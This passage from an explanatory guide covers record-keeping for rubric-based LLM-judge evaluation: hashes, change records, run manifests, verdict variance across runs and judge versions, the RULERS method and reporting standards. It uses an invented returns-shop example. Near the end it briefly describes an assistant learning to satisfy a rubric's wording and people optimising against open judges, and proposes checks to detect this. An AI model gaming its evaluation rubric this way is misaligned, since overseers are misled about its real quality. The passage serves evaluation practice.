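After the revised rubric passes its test, the shop can freeze it and start producing official scores. It also needs to keep records, because eventually a manager will ask why the average score fell in December, or a returns clerk will ask why the judge failed an answer that looks fine.

### Four reasons to keep records

People use the records for four purposes, each of which needs different material:

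| Purpose | What someone does | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the scores | Scores the same answers again with the same rubric and judge | Answers, frozen rubric, full prompts, exact judge version and settings, answer order, scoring code |
| Repeat the procedure | Makes a new rubric in the same way and checks whether it is similar | Source documents, seed rubric, drafting prompts, data splits, random seeds, every candidate with its score, stopping rule, instructions to reviewers |
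| Trace a verdict | Follows it back to a criterion and to words in the answer | Criterion number, the judge's raw output, quoted evidence, the answer |
| Trace a criterion | Finds out who wrote it and why | Old and new text, the cases behind the change, roles of author and approver, objections |

Another team should be able to rerun the scores with the materials that Jia and colleagues released for OpenRS, but could not repeat the experts' revisions.

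An auditor who reruns the shop's scoring code on the saved verdicts should get exactly the same averages, and any difference points to a mistake. If the auditor instead asks the judge model for new verdicts, a few will probably differ from the saved ones. Autorubric can save the judge's responses and reuse them when the model, prompts and main settings are the same. Reusing them reproduces every score but doesn't show whether the judge is consistent.

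### What to record

The frozen rubric needs a version number and a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If someone edits the rubric without recording the change, its hash will no longer match the one in the records.

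A matching hash does not prove when someone wrote the file, as Sunkavalli concedes in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that grade essays. The shop could email the hash to an outside auditor on the day it freezes the rubric, so that evidence of the date does not depend on the shop's own files.

The shop should record the judge's exact version, because a general name such as "latest" may refer to a different model next month. The software around the judge changes too. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their main tests on research reports and chatbot conversations with version 0.3.2 of Autorubric, but their paper describes version 1.5.3, which has different prompts and defaults, so someone using the newer version would not be repeating those tests. Autorubric's run record leaves out some prompts and options, so Rao and Callison-Burch tell users to keep the evaluation code and inputs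 as well.

The settings include the limit on output length, the amount of reasoning, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. The full text of the prompt can matter more than the temperature. In one test in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which is about judging how AI agents use software tools, changing the prompt's format moved the results by more than five percentage points. Changing the temperature moved one judge's results by at most 0.6 points. The effect of format varied a lot between models, so a team cannot assume that a small layout change is harmless.

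Raw outputs matter because they can reveal failures that the table of scores doesn't show. In a pilot for Han and Kim's study, 9 of 90 answers were cut off because one judge used up its output limit on reasoning. They also found that, with one provider, none of 20 test outputs followed the required format when requests were sent in batches, but all 20 did when requests were sent one at a time. In the final run, 27 of 129,770 outputs remained unreadable after a retry. If a team drops such outputs without reporting them, readers cannot tell how many were lost or whether they all came from long answers.

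For an automated search, the team should keep the random seeds and the rejected candidates with their scores. Without the rejected candidates' scores, a reader cannot estimate how much of the winning candidate's lead came from luck.

### A change record and a run manifest

A change record explains one edit to the rubric. The shop's record for its new deadline criterion might look like this, with invented names and dates:

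| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Rubric 1.0 to 1.2, criterion 1 (deadline), weight 5 |
| Old text | "The answer states that the customer has 30 days from delivery to return the item." |
| New text | "The answer gives the correct deadline for the return: 30 days from delivery, or a date or number of days left that follows from a delivery date in the conversation." |
| Related change | Code calculates the deadline and adds it to the judge's prompt |
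| Reason | The judge failed 9 of 120 development answers that gave the right deadline in another form |
| Author and reviewers | Assistant developer; two returns clerks |
| Rejected wording | "The answer gives the correct deadline for the return", which would give credit for guessed dates |
| Rejected version | 1.1, the new text without the calculated deadline, which passed 19 of 100 bad answers, against 12 for version 1.0 |
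| Objection | One clerk wanted every answer to state the 30-day rule as well as the date, so that customers could check it |
| Decision | Returns manager approved the new text on 16 November 2026, because a correct date is enough for the customer to act on |
| Test | 400 new held-out answers: agreement with staff 93.5%, against 85.5% for version 1.0 |
| Left open | Orders that arrive in several parcels |

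The entry on the objection may be the most useful. If customers complain that they cannot tell where the date came from, the shop will know that someone foresaw the problem and what the alternative was.

A run manifest describes one batch of scores. This one covers the shop's monthly check of its assistant:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Returns, November 2026, scored on 30 November |
| Answers | 500, one per conversation, drawn at random with seed 4471; file hash begins 90be17d2 |
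| Rubric | Version 1.2; hash begins 7c1e04aa |
| Policy | Returns policy of 3 March 2026 |
| Judge | example-judge-2026-09-15, through the provider's own service |
| Settings | Temperature 0, low reasoning, at most 512 tokens of output |
| Prompt | Version 7, full text saved; hash begins e2530b9f |
| Calls | One per criterion, 1,500 in all |
| Answer order | Not applicable, because the judge sees one answer at a time |
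| Failed outputs | 7 unreadable at first, 2 after one retry; both recorded as "cannot assess" and left out of the score |
| Scoring | Weights 5, 3 and -4, no clipping; code version a41f09c |
| Judge check | 100 fixed answers rescored; 2 verdicts differ from October's |
| Result | Average score 0.82; raw outputs saved with the run |

The rubric's version number links the two documents. To explain a disputed verdict, the clerk finds the answer in the raw outputs, reads the judge's reason, and looks up the criterion's history in the change record.

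### How much verdicts vary between runs

Even with everything in the manifest fixed, a judge can return a different verdict the next time. Han and Kim had five recent judge models score part of their material three times with the original rubrics. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge gave different scores:

| Judge | News summaries (scale of 1 to 5) | Medical answers (yes or no) | Chat replies (several scales) |
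|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 2.5% | 7.4% |

Every judge was most consistent on the yes-or-no verdicts. Haiku, which ran at temperature 0 with reasoning off, varied least. Clearer wording did not reliably improve consistency. On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses made Luna and Flash-Lite more consistent but Opus and Sonnet less consistent.

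Pairwise verdicts can be just as inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. At that rate, two runs would disagree about 23.5% of the time (2 × 0.136 × 0.864), close to Luna's figure for news summaries. However, Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the changes may come from order bias instead of randomness.

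Average scores vary much less between runs than single verdicts do. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images, had a judge score the same outputs three times and found that most models' averages barely moved. The shop's pass rate should be similarly steady. If two runs disagree on 25 of 500 answers and the changes are equally likely to go either way, the pass rate typically moves by √25/500, or one percentage point. This doesn't help the clerk with a disputed answer, because the verdict on that answer may be one of the 25 that changed.

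Lowering the temperature removes some of the variation. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored each of 30 answers five times at three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of its scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, though the judge ranked the answers about equally well at all three. Yagubyan found that temperature 0 made verdicts more consistent but did not stop them from changing.

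Another remedy is to score each answer several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, the majority needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Running that many trials on every answer would waste most of the work on easy cases. If a judge gives one verdict 86% of the time, a majority of three runs returns it about 95% of the time, but if it gives the verdict only 55% of the time, even 11 runs return it only about 63% of the time. The shop could run each answer three times and send it to a person if the verdicts differ.

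Repeated scoring makes a score more stable, but it cannot correct a judge that is consistently too strict. Sunkavalli had twelve judge models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced the typical error across the judges from 191 to 160 points. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements over particular essays, which a fixed correction cannot remove.

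### When the judge model changes or disappears

A new version of a judge can shift scores far more than a rerun does. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average score (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | -133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | -19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
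| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | -71 |

If a school had switched its judge model from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 during the year, its pupils' average score would have fallen by 133 points even with no change in their writing. The direction of such a shift is also hard to predict, since one Sonnet upgrade made the judge more lenient and the next made it stricter.

These models have different names, so users at least know when they are switching. But a provider can also change the model behind an existing name. To detect that, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the data collection. The check instead revealed that the provider had closed Sonnet 4 to accounts like Sunkavalli's partway through the study, and the model never scored the English essays. Nobody can now rerun its Portuguese scoring through such an account, but auditors can still check the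 calculations using the saved raw outputs.

The number of fixed answers a team needs depends on the smallest shift it wants to detect. If the differences between two versions' scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average difference over m answers has a standard error of

σ/√m

The lowest σ that Sunkavalli measured was 47 points. At that σ, the standard error with 20 essays is 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is 1.8 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points, so the same shift is about 4 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100.

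The shop uses 100 fixed answers and keeps the old judge's verdicts, so it can compare a new judge with the old one even after the provider retires the old one. Suppose a new version changes ten verdicts on the deadline, nine of them from "met" to "unmet". A sign test gives p = 0.02, so the new judge is probably stricter. Staff should check those ten answers before the shop decides whether to adopt the new judge. The shop should not put the two judges' monthly averages on one chart unless it rescores the earlier months with the new judge.

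Open-weight judges, whose files anyone can download, remove the risk that a provider will retire the model. The shop can keep the files, record their hash, and run the same model for years. But identical files do not guarantee identical verdicts. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 physics essays six times at temperature 0, through two hosting companies. The marks still varied between runs, and the change of company did not cause the variation.

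In the same test, the model ranked the essays fairly consistently from run to run, but its ranking had little or no correlation with the human one (-0.07 to 0.26).

### RULERS: a locked rubric with quoted evidence

Saving a rubric's text does not fix how a judge reads it. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), Hong, Yao and colleagues describe RULERS, a method that settles as much of the interpretation as possible before scoring starts. It has three stages:

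1. **Lock the rubric.** A model turns a human rubric into a fixed bundle, which contains the qualities to score, a checklist, descriptions of the score levels, and rules about evidence. Software saves the bundle, computes its hash, and uses it unchanged for every text.
2. **Judge with quotations.** The judge marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supports its verdicts with exact words from numbered sentences. Ordinary code checks that the words appear where the judge said they do.
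3. **Calibrate to human scores.** A regression on 200 human-scored texts combines the judge's results into one number. Software then maps that number to the human scale, so that a text ranking above 70% of the calibration texts gets the score at the same point in the human distribution.

The score for one quality depends on the share of available points. If five items receive 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the share is 6/10, which becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

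For the shop, a "met" verdict on the directions would have to quote something like "open your order and choose Return", which a clerk could check in seconds. Some verdicts can't be supported by a quotation. For example, if an answer never mentions the order page, no sentence in it proves the omission. RULERS allows broader descriptions for qualities such as overall flow, and lower confidence or human review where a short quotation can't decide the verdict.

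Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on four sets of human-scored texts with four judge models from 2024, and it agreed best with the human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations. The other methods did not get the 200 labels, so Hong and colleagues also gave them the same calibration. These are the weighted kappas with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Texts | Best other method | Best other method, calibrated | RULERS |
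|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.557 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.294 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

The advantage is large on both kinds of essay. On the summaries and the data descriptions, the remaining gaps are small enough to be due to chance. With only 100 labels, a calibrated one-step prompt outperformed RULERS on the summaries, 0.374 to 0.339.

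It is less certain that locking the rubric caused the gains. When the judge had to reinterpret the original rubric each time, agreement fell on all four sets, by 0.024 to 0.066, but no drop was more than about 1.4 times its standard error, assuming the two scores are independent. A locked rubric would still be useful for record-keeping, even if it did not improve accuracy.

Hong and colleagues also repeated the first stage three times for each set of texts, a small test of whether the same procedure gives a similar rubric. Every bundle had the same qualities and 20 checklist items, but the prompt supplies the list of qualities and sets the number of items. Other features varied a lot. For the summaries, the number of items requiring a quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The comparison does not cover the scores the bundles would produce, which would be a better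 test of similarity.

The audit trail also has gaps, because a quotation can be exact without supporting the verdict. In the published example, the final score also depends on the essay's length, which the regression receives along with the four quality scores. Longer essays may well deserve higher marks on average, but a pupil who asked why an essay got a 4 could not get a full answer from the quoted sentences.

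### What reporting standards ask for

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) is the most detailed guide written specifically for judge models. It has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Users report which models and prompts they tried, whether testing led them to change the criteria, and when they decided to stop. They also give the final judge's version, settings and prompts, the date they used it, and how they computed the score. If the model is proprietary, they say whether they offer an open alternative, since the provider may change or withdraw the model without notice.

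The cards would cover most of the shop's manifest but less of its change record. Some of their 45 questions cover how the team chose and validated its criteria, but none covers rejected wording, reviewers' objections or the judge's raw outputs. A team could answer every question and still be unable to explain a single verdict. The agreement checklist by Rao and Callison-Burch is narrower and covers the statistics.

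Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a shorter reporting format for AI evaluations in general. They identify reproducibility, accessibility and accountability as the weak points of current reports. Because their format is a summary, it could supplement the detailed records but not replace them.

Official guidance is mostly voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a group of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises outside evaluators on automated tests, and three of its recommendations apply directly to rubrics:

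- Use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for all the systems in a comparison.
- If the rubric changes after early results, document what changed, why, and how the change affected the results.
- Check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems at companies that build or use them.

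According to the International Network's summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The requirement is in an appendix to the code's chapter on safety and security. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects what the test was meant to measure and not a flaw in the test. External validity means that the result holds under real conditions. The chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, so it does not apply to a shop that uses a model to answer questions about returns.

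### Openness and its limits

Research projects differ in what they let outsiders check:

| Project | What it releases or plans to release | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Scores with raw outputs, rubrics, the log of fixed-essay checks, changes to the plan, analysis code | The text of the English essays |
| Han and Kim | Code, frozen rubrics, item numbers, judge scores | Source texts, requests and the judges' responses |
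| Hong and colleagues | Code, and a shortened example of one essay's path to its score | The full essay, and the bundle's hash, in that example |

Han and Kim's release should let others recompute the agreement figures, but without the judges' responses, outsiders could not trace a verdict to its reason. Their paper partly makes up for this with a dated list of changes to the plan. The list records that they relaxed a test after a judge failed it, so readers can decide whether that change was fair.

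Teams often have good reasons to withhold some material. The licence for Sunkavalli's English essays forbids republishing them, so Sunkavalli releases the scores with each essay's official number and a program that checks whether a user's own copy of the essays has the right fingerprint. The shop's customer messages contain names and addresses, so it can give an auditor access to the originals and publish only the rubric, the totals and a few invented examples. Published records can identify reviewers by role, with the names in a private file. Hashing the names would not hide them, since anyone with a staff list could hash each name and look for a match.

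Publishing a rubric also makes it easier to exploit. Hong and colleagues warn that people may learn the scoring patterns of an open, standardised judge and optimise for them. They suggest regular reviews of the rubric, checks for unusual scores, and human spot checks. A benchmark's authors can also publish only the rubric's hash at the start and its text after the competition. This proves that they did not change the rubric during the competition, but competitors have to work without seeing it, and nobody can point out a bad criterion until it has already affected the scores.

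Keeping the rubric secret would not help the shop much, because its own developers are best placed to exploit it and need to read it to improve the assistant. The shop would do better to publish the criteria internally and withhold the test answers from the developers. Each month, returns staff could also label a small random sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's average score rises while the share of answers that staff would send stays flat, the assistant has probably learned to satisfy the rubric's wording.

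A rubric can be wrong even when its records are complete. Suppose the shop extends its return period to 45 days and nobody updates the criterion. The judge will fail every answer that gives the correct deadline, yet every hash will still match, the judge will quote the right sentences, and an auditor who reruns the scores will get the same averages. The auditor can find the mistake only by comparing the policy date in the manifest with the policy now on the shop's website.
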